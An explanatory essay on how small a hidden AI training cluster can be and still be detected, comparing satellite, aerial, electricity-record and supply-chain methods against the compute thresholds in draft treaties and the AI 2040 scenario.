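# How small an AI training cluster can be and still be detected

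## Compute, power and what it means to detect a cluster

An AI training cluster is a group of specialised computer chips wired together to work on one model. During training, software adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers using a large body of data. Running the finished model is called inference. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips or far more, which need a building, a large electricity supply and cooling equipment. An outsider can in principle observe all of these, but it is much less clear how small a cluster must be to escape detection.

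### Why anyone would look

The usual reason to detect clusters is to enforce a limit on training. No treaty in force sets such a limit, but several groups have drafted one. The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above a set size and place nearly all AI chips under inspection. Each member would have 120 days to list its clusters and move them to declared sites. MIRI expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it soon, and writes in its *Summary* (2026) that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

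Such an inventory fails if it leaves out much. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) split enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, steering new chips into monitored sites, and finding undeclared chips that already exist. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail before the other two as the forbidden clusters get smaller, and without it inspectors watch only the machines that owners choose to show. A member of MIRI's staff, writing about covert projects, guesses that chips equivalent to 10,000 to 500,000 Nvidia H100s would go undetected, but says nobody knows. That guess is a total across all hidden sites, so it is an upper bound on the size of the largest one but gives little information about the typical one.

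Governments have reason to look for AI training clusters even without a treaty. A defence ministry needs an estimate of a rival's chips to predict how soon the rival could train a model of a given size, and a state that hopes to deter a project by threatening to disrupt it has to know where the machines are.

A hidden cluster is a group of AI chips whose owner has not declared its existence or location to those entitled to know. A cluster on a well-known company campus can therefore be hidden. If inspectors have the address of an unmarked warehouse, the cluster inside it is not hidden.

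### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, which for large models can be around 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. A slow cluster can reach any total if it runs long enough. People often confuse FLOP with FLOP/s, partly because both are written as "FLOPs". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) treats the total as a rough proxy for what a model can do and the speed as a measure of what a site could train.

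Chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, are called accelerators. To compare clusters of different chips, analysts convert their computing speed to H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the speed of one Nvidia H100. Scher and colleagues put that speed at 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. The format has to be stated because the same chip does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The draft treaty counts operations either in the format used or as their FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers can't gain extra allowance by switching to shorter numbers. H100e measures only speed. Memory and the links between chips also matter for training, though the drafters judge them less important.

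No training run uses the full speed of its chips, which spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. MIRI, explaining its limits, calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. This assumes that every chip runs at its peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s throughout, for a total of 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the same run would take five years.

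IT power is what the servers and network equipment draw. Facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses, and the ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. A site whose servers draw 10 megawatts (MW) and whose cooling and losses take another 3 MW has a facility power of 13 MW and a PUE of 1.3. An observer at the fence or the substation can measure roughly the facility power, but estimating the number of chips requires the IT power. If the observer measures 13 MW and doesn't know the PUE, the IT power could be 11.8 MW (PUE 1.1) or 8.7 MW (PUE 1.5), and the estimated number of chips would change accordingly.

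A megawatt (MW) is a million watts. An American home uses a little over a kilowatt on average over a year, so 1 MW can supply about 800 homes, 10 MW about 8,000, and 100 MW about 80,000. That is enough for all the homes in a city of about 200,000 people, but not its shops and factories.

Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. Heat rejection is the equipment and process a data centre uses to release this heat outdoors, and an observer can often learn more from it than from the building. Rack density is the IT power in each server rack, measured in kilowatts. For a given load, denser racks need less floor space, so the building can be smaller, but the power and heat stay the same.

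The detection floor of a method is the smallest facility, in megawatts of facility power, that the method finds reliably under stated conditions. A floor means little without those conditions, which include the searcher's access. Koopmanschap and Barten note that satellites work without the consent of the country below, while aircraft need access to airspace and electricity records need a cooperative utility. Billing data might therefore have a low floor in the searcher's own country but not reliably reveal a facility of any size in a hostile one. The floor also depends on whether the owner is trying to hide the site and how often a method must succeed to count as reliable.

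### Search, confirmation and classification

Detection can mean three different tasks. Search is finding a site that nobody had suspected. Confirmation is checking whether a suspicion about a known address is right. Classification is distinguishing AI work from other computing at a site that clearly houses many computers.

Koopmanschap and Barten regard satellite imagery as a first filter in a search. Sensors that pick up ground vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions must be near the suspect building, so they can only confirm a suspicion. Electricity records may reveal a large, steady load but not its purpose. Cryptocurrency mines also draw power evenly around the clock, and American officials have identified 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW.

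Classification is harder when the rule covers only training, because the same accelerators also run inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) separates locating chips from checking what known chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart think power consumption and similar external measurements would probably not be enough to determine how a deceptive state is using its chips, though temporary access to the code would help.

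Confirming a suspected cluster and finding an unknown one are different tasks, but evidence about one is often cited as evidence about the other. The research group Epoch AI has catalogued many of the largest AI data centres, partly with satellite imagery. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, public sources and earlier research supplied the candidates, and permits, company documents and imagery then confirmed the details. The catalogue is therefore good evidence that imagery can confirm a large site, but weak evidence about whether it can find one without prior leads.

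### One cluster among 100,000 buildings

Search has a statistical difficulty that the other jobs mostly don't have, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a region has 100,000 buildings and exactly one holds a cluster. An analyst's method flags a real cluster 95% of the time and misses it the other 5%; these misses are false negatives. The method also wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings, which are false positives.

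The 99,999 ordinary buildings produce about 1,000 false alarms, and the cluster produces at most one true alarm. A flagged building therefore has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding the cluster. The chance is this low because the base rate, the share of all buildings that hold a cluster, is only 1 in 100,000 here.

The search still cut 100,000 candidates to 1,000. A second test with the same error rates would leave about ten false alarms and probably the cluster itself, which is few enough buildings for inspectors to visit. But the second test could also miss the cluster, which raises the total risk of missing it from 5% to nearly 10%.

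This only works if the two tests make their mistakes on different buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten call imagery and power records independent channels, which is fair for a cluster disguised as an ordinary building, because its power draw may still reveal it, but doubtful for false alarms. Their list of buildings with chillers like those of a 1 MW data centre includes hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and so does their list of buildings with a similar steady load. Both tests could mistake a big hospital for a data centre, so the second test would remove fewer false alarms than calculated.

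A false-positive rate of 1% is also high, since it means 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 buildings without a cluster. About 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, so a search that flagged every such building with a tower would raise some 3,000 alarms per 100,000. An analyst can do better by looking for the tall ground-mounted arrays that large data centres use. How many alarms are tolerable depends on how hard each one is to check. Scher and colleagues propose that a council, made up at first of the United States and China, approve each challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site), and it seems unlikely to approve a thousand.

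Treaty partners may care even more about searches that find nothing, since a search of a compliant country should find nothing. Suppose an analyst initially thought there was a 50% chance that the region held a cluster, and inspectors then cleared every flagged building. The chance that a hidden cluster remains is about 1 in 21 if the method misses 5% of clusters, but 1 in 3 if it misses half.

### Where the legal lines lie

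The rules differ enormously in how small a cluster the searcher has to find. They include the draft treaty, two laws with compute thresholds and three other notable proposals. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to hold off extinction by AI for at least 20 years. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) argues for hard caps on both training and inference. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a "pause button" built on control of chips. The H100e figures below are conversions at FP16 speed.

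| Law or proposal | Total training compute | Speed of a cluster or running model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | None |
| California SB 53 | "Frontier model" above 10^26 FLOP, fine-tuning included | None |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of existing models; monitoring above 10^22 | Registration and declared site above 16 H100e |
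| Miotti and colleagues | Ban above 10^27 FLOP; licence above 10^25 | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100e); licence above 10^17 (about 100) |
| Aguirre | Ban above 10^27 FLOP; registration above 10^25 | Ban on inference above 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100e); extra checks on clusters from 10^18 (about 1,000) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as an example of a first ceiling | 10^20 FLOP/s, as an example (about 100,000 H100e) |

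Neither law forbids a training run for exceeding its compute threshold, but a developer who exceeds it takes on duties. The 2023 American executive order, since rescinded, worked the same way, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for governments from the campaign group ControlAI, repeats the two licence thresholds in the group's plan, *A Narrow Path*. Koopmanschap and Barten, who collected the figures for all four proposals, list 10^25 FLOP as a strict limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose paper describes it only as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite as a trigger for closer scrutiny.

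The thresholds in the draft bans range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. For runs of equal length and utilisation, the smallest cluster an inspector has to find under the strictest draft is a thousandth the size of the smallest under the loosest.

Unlike the other limits, the 16-H100 limit is meant to make an illegal training run on unregistered chips impractically slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, work on a task together or have fast enough links, so three eight-chip servers in one building exceed the limit. MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 probably cannot be reliably monitored, and that ease of monitoring had little influence on its choice of thresholds.

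There is no agreed compute threshold above which a training run is dangerous. MIRI writes that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, or even an automated AI researcher. The known scaling laws predict a model's statistical error from its training compute, but nobody can reliably infer the model's abilities from that error, and the laws assume that algorithms and data don't change. MIRI therefore set its ban below the size of models it considers safe, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, to allow for this uncertainty. LawAI, a legal research group, told California's advisers that a model does not usually change category at "some talismanic number". Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as the best metric now available for choosing which models deserve scrutiny, a weaker claim than that it measures danger. JOLT Digest's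 *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) criticizes legislation that uses a fixed threshold because any such figure becomes outdated as training methods improve.

One reader of MIRI's explanation objected that 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100, might be enough for superintelligence. No one could enforce a limit that low, so the reader concluded that a plan should start from what inspectors can enforce.

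## The view that a frontier cluster is too large to hide

A frontier run is a training run close to the largest of its day. Some researchers think nobody could keep one secret, because the buildings are too big and give off too much heat. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), wrote that it is "hard to hide the massive chillers" that cool billions of dollars' worth of equipment. The AI policy news site Transformer, in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (2025), extended the claim to a run divided among several data centres, writing that each would still be "too big to keep secret".

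### Why size gives a cluster away

The argument starts from the growth of frontier clusters. In mid-2024 the leading data centres had about 100,000 H100e each. Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 site to have 1.4 million in 2026. It also expected the largest training run of late 2027 to use around 2.5 million if runs keep growing as they have. Transformer cites forecasts that a frontier run will need 5,000 MW by 2030, enough to power New York City. Newer chips do more work per watt, but developers have added computing power faster than efficiency has improved, so electricity use keeps rising.

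A 1,000 MW cluster turns its power into heat, and moving that heat outdoors takes rows of chillers or cooling towers. Epoch AI estimates a facility's power by measuring this equipment in satellite and aerial photographs. Camouflaging the building would not remove the heat, and an owner who cut the cooling would have to slow the chips down.

Construction also takes long enough for satellites to photograph it many times. For the sites in Epoch AI's catalogue, the time from the start of construction to 1,000 MW ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites pass over most land about every five days, so even a one-year build gives them about 70 chances to photograph the site, or fewer when clouds block the view.

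Cost also makes a frontier cluster hard to hide. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at about $30 billion per 1,000 MW of facility power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, expects the biggest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, so one secret site of 1,000 MW would cost more than 4% of that total. The owner also needs a grid connection or a private power station, and a large workforce that knows about the site. Splitting the run across several sites adds the cost of fibre-optic cable between them. Microsoft alone has signed more than $10 billion of fibre deals to link its data centres, according to Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Transformer, which interviewed the compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, reports that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres for a frontier run, even across several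 locations, so a government would have few companies to watch.

The money trail is good evidence of a cluster when the owner is a company in an open economy. It is much weaker when the owner is a government, which can pay from a secret budget and tell its own utility to keep quiet. Heat and building work don't depend on who owns the site, and at 1,000 MW the evidence from them looks very strong. Analysts might mistake the purpose of such a complex, but few countries have many of them, so inspectors could ask about every one.

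### The Plan A estimate

The best-known number on this side of the debate comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the forecast *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and put off superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but gives it only a 3% to 15% chance of happening.

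Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, reported that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but is not a listed author, says that most chips sit in data centres "the size of small cities", which are hard to hide, and that inspectors can trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

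Hamamoto (2026) points out in *What Is AI 2040?* that the scenario's main text gives a slightly different figure, with each side confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100e declare them first. Within a year the inventory covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100e. About 1% of sales still cannot be traced, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners have retired the chips. Satellite imagery then reveals half of that 1% in data centres, and the governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who comes forward with the rest.

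The scenario's Covert Project Supplement models a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins one year before the deal. It estimates how much computing power China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, assuming that China diverts chips competently and the United States carries out Plan A's measures competently. The 80% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power at the start of the deal, and the median is about 1.5 million H100e. Alexander's remainder of 1.5% is just above the pessimistic end of that interval, so it looks more like a cautious bound than a best guess.

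The result depends heavily on these assumptions. A diversion that began three years before the deal would presumably yield more chips. The standard of proof also matters, since American analysts might suspect a site long before they had unambiguous evidence. The authors say they had differing intuitions while writing and remain very uncertain.

In their model, a covert project has around a 10% chance of matching top human experts in every field before 2040 without being detected. The chance of detection is less than 90%, because some projects go undetected but advance too slowly to reach that level. They put the chance that the deal itself will collapse or badly weaken by then much higher, at about 50%.

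### The missing 1.5% in chips and megawatts

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so 1.5% is 3 million. Colossus 2 provides a basis for converting this to power. It has 1.4 million H100e at a site of at least 1,000 MW, which is at least 0.7 kilowatts of facility power per H100e.

| Quantity in the scenario | H100e | Facility power at 0.7 kW per H100e |
|---|---|---|
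| Alexander's remainder, 1.5% of the world's chips | 3,000,000 | 2,100 MW |
| Median estimate of what China could divert | 1,500,000 | 1,050 MW |
| Covert project in one branch of the story | 500,000 | 350 MW |
| Low end of the interval, 0.1% | 200,000 | 140 MW |
| Smallest company holding in the inventory | 2,800 | 2 MW |

If the chips of 2029 are twice as efficient, the power figures halve. If the hidden chips are old H100s, they roughly double.

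The remaining 1.5% is 3 million H100e, which is a lot of computing power by recent standards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving customers combined. The world had around 20 million H100e at the time, so OpenAI's share was about 2 to 3 million.

A single site of 2,100 MW would also be about as easy to see as any data centre on Earth. If the argument from size is right, the missing chips must be spread over many smaller sites. The argument limits how big each hidden site can be but does little to limit how many there are.

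The 98.5% figure depends less on size than Alexander's account suggests. In the scenario, sales records account for 99% of the chips and imagery for another half a per cent. In late 2025 Epoch AI's catalogue covered 13 of the largest American data centres, which together held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters at the time, by the Carnegie Endowment's count, so a lot of American computing power must have been in smaller sites. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the case for Plan A, put about 99% of AI computing power in "large, declarable data centres", which can only be true if "large" includes sites far below 1,000 MW.

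Those records have been unreliable in at least one country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e (median 660,000) into China through 2025 in violation of American export controls. That range is 1.5% to 8% of the world stock of 20 million, and even the low end is as large as Alexander's whole remainder.

The comparison isn't quite fair to Plan A. Chips that smugglers hid from American customs may now be running in well-known Chinese data centres, where inspectors would find them on the first visit. Plan A also gives each side access to the other's sites, which no export-control officer has today. But outside accounting is still rough. The estimate's upper bound is more than five times its lower bound, while Plan A needs accounts accurate to about 1%.

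### The debate over the hidden chips

When the AI Futures Project announced the scenario, one reader asked why a covert project would need more than ten years for work that an open race would finish in about one, especially since Plan A makes nearly all AI research public. An author replied that computing power drives progress and that the covert project would have only about 500,000 H100e, compared with 200 million worldwide, about half of which go to AI research and development. For the same reason, the plan tries to get most improvement from adding chips and as little as possible from better algorithms, which a covert project could copy once they were published.

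The author added that by 2040 both sides would be very confident that no covert project existed, thanks to lie detectors and better ways to verify what AI systems are doing. Much of that confidence depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. Elsewhere in the discussion, an author put the chance of such lie detectors appearing at about two in three, given the scenario's other assumptions.

Another reader proposed dismantling the world's chip industry instead. An author answered that 100,000 hidden GPUs would give little strategic advantage under Plan A, where the declared data centres keep growing, but might matter much more in a world without a chip industry, because a covert project could improve its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold over a decade while everyone else made no progress. The reader replied that the American and Chinese governments would probably be too afraid of AI to try,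 doubted that anyone else could hide 100,000 GPUs, and thought most of the GPUs would break within about five years anyway.

The authors' defence differs from the one about chillers. They accept that a cluster of 100,000 or even 500,000 H100e might stay hidden for years, but argue that it would be too small to catch up. That may reassure a government worried about losing a race, but it is less reassuring to anyone who thinks a particular level of capability is dangerous whoever else has it. A covert project could reach that level while still far behind the leaders.

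The main criticism, raised by a reader, is that researchers will probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and limits on giant data centres would then no longer protect anyone. The reader wanted legal restrictions on publishing AI research, like those on military radar. An author replied that restricting what researchers may tell one another would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but was open to a stricter version if there were enough political will. The plan does try to slow algorithmic progress, partly by making companies publish their discoveries, which gives them less reason to fund research. Romeo Dean, one of the authors, has since conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation.

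Plan A's supporters call its verification "trustless", meaning that it works even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties must still trust the first declarations of who owns what, which are supposed to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power. This is a fair point, because if a country understates how many chips it made before the deal, inspectors could find every declared chip and still not know what share they had missed. Plan A would put auditors in the few chip factories, but they can count only what the factories make after they arrive.

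### How large a dangerous run has to be

This view holds only if a dangerous training run stays near frontier size. Alexander acknowledges that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, deals of this kind become impossible, because anyone could be hiding "a few scattered supercomputers". One of the scenario's readers wanted this to be the plan's main tripwire, with the parties continuing to check whether frontier AI still needs enormous amounts of computing power. Transformer raises a related concern about reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. It needs less communication between chips, so a shift towards it could make large sites and heavy fibre links less necessary.

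The size of a dangerous run also depends on where a treaty sets its limit. *A Narrow Path* would ban training at 10^27 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, a 100-day run of that size takes about 290,000 H100e, which draw roughly 200 MW at 0.7 kilowatts each. That is a fifth of the size of the sites Epoch AI had in mind, but still a very large building project. MIRI's draft treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a 100-day run of that size takes about 290 H100e and 0.2 MW, as much electricity as 160 American homes use.

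## The view that detection fails as dangerous runs get smaller

The argument from size supports a treaty only while the training runs it forbids stay big. *How to Catch a GPU*, which Koopmanschap and Barten published in July 2026, examines how long that will last. It is the fullest statement of the view that searchers can find frontier clusters today but will lose that ability as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Koopmanschap and Barten call control of hardware above a compute threshold a promising way to enforce a treaty, and they want to know how low the threshold can go.

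### Why the search for hidden chips fails first

They start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. An agreement therefore has to solve all three problems they identify (monitored chips, new chips and undeclared chips), because a violator could exploit any one left unsolved.

Koopmanschap and Barten look for each enforcement measure's breaking point, the compute threshold below which the measure stops working. The agreement is enforceable only down to the highest breaking point among the three problems. Suppose inspectors could track declared and new chips at any scale but could find hidden clusters only above 10,000 H100e. A ban on smaller runs would then bind only the owners who had declared their chips.

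Monitoring declared chips should lose the least effectiveness as the threshold falls. Inspectors watch each chip individually, so a lower threshold doesn't by itself make any chip harder to watch. Control of new chips depends on a supply chain with few manufacturers, and Koopmanschap and Barten think the chain is unlikely to become less concentrated in the coming years. A search for hidden chips depends on traces, which are weaker at a smaller site because it gives off less heat, employs fewer people and attracts less public notice.

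Control of new chips may be somewhat less secure. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves expect training to become possible on consumer graphics cards, which a treaty that tracked only data-centre accelerators would miss. They also admit that neither of the two easier problems has been fully solved yet.

Most policy work has gone into keeping monitored chips under control, which is the problem least sensitive to size. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and found that they concentrate on this problem and give less attention to new chips and hidden ones. The two reviewers still don't advise all researchers to switch to detection, because progress there may be harder to make.

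The problems also affect one another over time. If inspectors controlled every new chip, the owner of a hidden cluster could not replace chips that failed, so the cluster would slowly shrink. Meanwhile, each surviving chip would become more useful as training methods improved. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze each threshold at a single point in time, so their analysis can't show which effect would be larger.

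### The breaking point at four sizes

The paper compares sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100e, at roughly one kilowatt of facility power per H100e. The table gives the paper's ratings for three physical detection methods and the size of run each site could complete in 100 days at 40% utilisation.

| | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 100 MW | 10 MW | 1 MW | 0.1 MW |
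| 100-day run, in FLOP | 3.4 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^23 |
| Satellites, no concealment | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Satellites, concealment | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft, no concealment | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Aircraft, concealment | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Electricity records, no concealment | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
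| Electricity records, concealment | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

At 100,000 H100e, all three methods can detect a site that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding a site this big would be difficult but don't rule it out. Such a cluster would take about 290 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, the level at which *A Narrow Path* would ban training.

Satellites and aircraft can still find an unconcealed site of 10,000 H100e, mainly because it needs heavy cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. Electricity records help less because many factories draw as much power. According to the ratings, all three methods fail if the owner hides the site. The cluster would take eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so it poses little threat to a ban set that high, but it would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in three days.

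A site of 1,000 H100e has cooling equipment that resembles that of many ordinary buildings, and satellites can't pick it out even if its owner hasn't disguised it. Aerial photographs help a little because they show finer detail, and electricity records also help a little. A site of 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container, and none of the three methods finds it. It could still reach MIRI's limit in about 290 days.

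*Is a Pause Enforceable? New Paper Out* (2026), the post that announced the paper, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as the forbidden run needs more than about 10,000 H100e, though concealment may raise this figure. A reader replied with the paper's own statement that searchers cannot fully rule out hidden facilities even at 100,000 H100e.

The reader was right to stress this, because the 10,000 figure applies to an owner who isn't hiding anything, such as a company that built its cluster before any treaty existed or never got round to declaring it. It fits poorly for a government that has signed a treaty and means to break it. For that government, the paper supports a threshold somewhere above 10,000 H100e, and possibly above 100,000, below which detection fails. The same reader pointed out that some supporters of a pause would let people go on using existing models. Many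 sites would then legitimately be full of busy chips, making a forbidden run harder to pick out.

### How firm the 10,000 figure is

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on one small open study, which tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images. They argue that a single study is enough to show that detection is possible at 10,000 H100e, but not enough to rule it out below that. Someone might find smaller sites with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that don't appear in public research.

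Defenders of verification can reasonably reply that if a volunteer with public images can find a 10 MW site, a government with sharper images, other sensors and informants should do at least as well. The smallest detectable site would then be no larger than 10 MW, and could be much smaller. Scher and Thiergart mention methods already in use for detecting underground construction, and the public study tested no such methods.

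The reply holds only for sites that nobody is hiding, and it assumes that the volunteer's result is sound. Software that found all 30 sites in a small test might still miss as many as one in ten in a longer trial. Scher and Thiergart rate satellite searches as highly feasible within a year, but they doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and they think it may be hard to tell data centres from other industrial buildings.

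A real search suggests that the smallest detectable site is larger, at least for people who begin with public documents. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI said that some data centres are so obscure that no news story, rumour or database mentions them, and that many sites under 100 MW "could add up to significant levels of AI compute". That is ten times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten say detection fails, even though most American owners have no reason to hide. Epoch AI's reliance on such leads explains part of the gap, but nobody has yet shown in public that scanning images of a whole country would find the 10 MW sites that the documents miss.

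Concealment is the largest gap in the evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten call it under-investigated and don't estimate how much it raises the minimum detectable cluster size. Their only upper limit comes from chip sales, which leave perhaps a million chips without a known owner, so a hidden cluster could not be much larger than that. Public research provides very little evidence about where between 10,000 and a million chips a determined government would be caught.

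### Whether dangerous runs will keep shrinking

Detection will fail in the way Koopmanschap and Barten fear only if the compute needed for a dangerous model falls faster than detection improves. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous run needs a million H100e today and searchers can reliably find any site above 10,000. If the requirement falls threefold each year, it drops below that threshold in a little over four years. Halving the threshold would delay this by less than eight months. To keep up indefinitely, searchers would have to lower the threshold threefold every year.

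More efficient chips make detection harder still, because sensors respond to heat and power, not to the number of operations. A 10 MW site holds 10,000 H100e at one kilowatt each, and about 14,000 at the 0.7 kilowatts of a newer site such as Colossus 2, but it looks much the same from above.

As training gets more efficient, a given level of performance costs less, so dangerous runs can shrink and more people can carry them out. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls this wider access to a given level of performance the access effect. The same improvements let the biggest spenders train still better models, which the paper calls the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore reach each new ability first, which gives everyone else some warning. A treaty that stopped the leaders would presumably remove much of that warning, and inspectors would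 have to guess what size of run had become dangerous.

In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues assume the access effect will occur. They expect that models trained at their 10^24 limit will be more capable, perhaps far more, by the time a treaty takes effect. To slow the fall in the compute needed for a given capability, they would ban research into better training algorithms and check on researchers through interviews and whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten leave it to later work to estimate how much time such a ban would gain.

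*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is the main challenge to the premise. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. The improvements they tested explained less than a tenfold gain. Using other published work, they estimated that the remaining improvements gave a further gain of less than tenfold, for a total of less than a hundredfold in small runs.

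Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at larger scale. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimate by extrapolation that the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data produced 88% of the progress they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that progress has favoured developers with a lot of compute. If so, the owner of a small hidden cluster would gain less from new algorithms than the headline figure implies.

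This is less reassuring for inspectors than it sounds, because "small" in these experiments means models of up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the fitted curves begin at 10^16 FLOP. A hidden cluster of only 100 H100e could do more than thirty million times that much computation in 100 days. Every site in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison is huge by this standard, and could already use most of the gains that depend on scale.

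Another problem is that savings that grow with scale are largest for the abilities that used to be out of reach. If a new algorithm saves a factor of 10 on small runs and 1,000 on enormous ones, an ability that used to need an enormous run now needs a thousandth of the compute. The study does undermine the assumption that the compute requirement falls steadily each year. If a few large discoveries produced most of the progress, the requirement may hardly change for years and then drop below the detection floor when someone publishes the next one. Searchers who had planned around an average rate would be badly prepared for such a drop.

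*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers on small budgets catch up with the leaders, and finds that this kind of scale-dependent progress doesn't change its results. Secrecy could matter more, because catching up could slow substantially if leading companies keep their best methods to themselves. Small developers would still catch up eventually, as long as some progress is shared. How long that takes is crucial for a treaty, since its supporters might only be asking for a ten-year delay.

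In the most extreme version of the premise, a dangerous run needs almost no compute. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), revisits an old scenario in which a small team builds a superintelligence with very little hardware, a "brain in a box in a basement". Like the *AI 2040* reader who wanted limits on publishing research, Byrnes expects a new kind of algorithm to make something like this possible. He thinks tens of thousands of people or groups around the world could then train a superintelligence from scratch. His forecast depends on a discovery that no one has made yet, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten's argument requires only that existing trends in chips and algorithms continue.

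## The view that chips and people are easier to trace than buildings

Smaller clusters are harder to find with satellites, aircraft or electricity records. Some researchers think inspectors wouldn't need to rely on these methods very much, because even a cluster in a disguised building needs chips, which come from a few factories, and staff, who may talk. If these researchers are right, the size of the smallest building a satellite can pick out matters less than it seems.

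Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings give this view some support. Information gathering, which covers informants, sales records, building permits and company documents, still partly works on an unconcealed site of 100 H100e, where the other three methods they rated fail.

### Chips before buildings

Scher and Thiergart would locate AI hardware mainly by following chips through the supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". They think covert sites may be hard to detect, and they expect developers to get better at training across many sites at once, which makes any single building less important. The supply chain also depends on only a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

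In Scher and Thiergart's procedure, inspectors first establish where every chip is on a starting date, either by checking owners' declarations in person or by counting chips at the factory. After that, they have to make sure no chip leaves its site unnoticed. Security cameras could do this today if governments gave access to the buildings. Future chips might also report their own location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the reply time limits how far away a chip can be. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, so this method probably has to wait for chips that are harder to tamper with.

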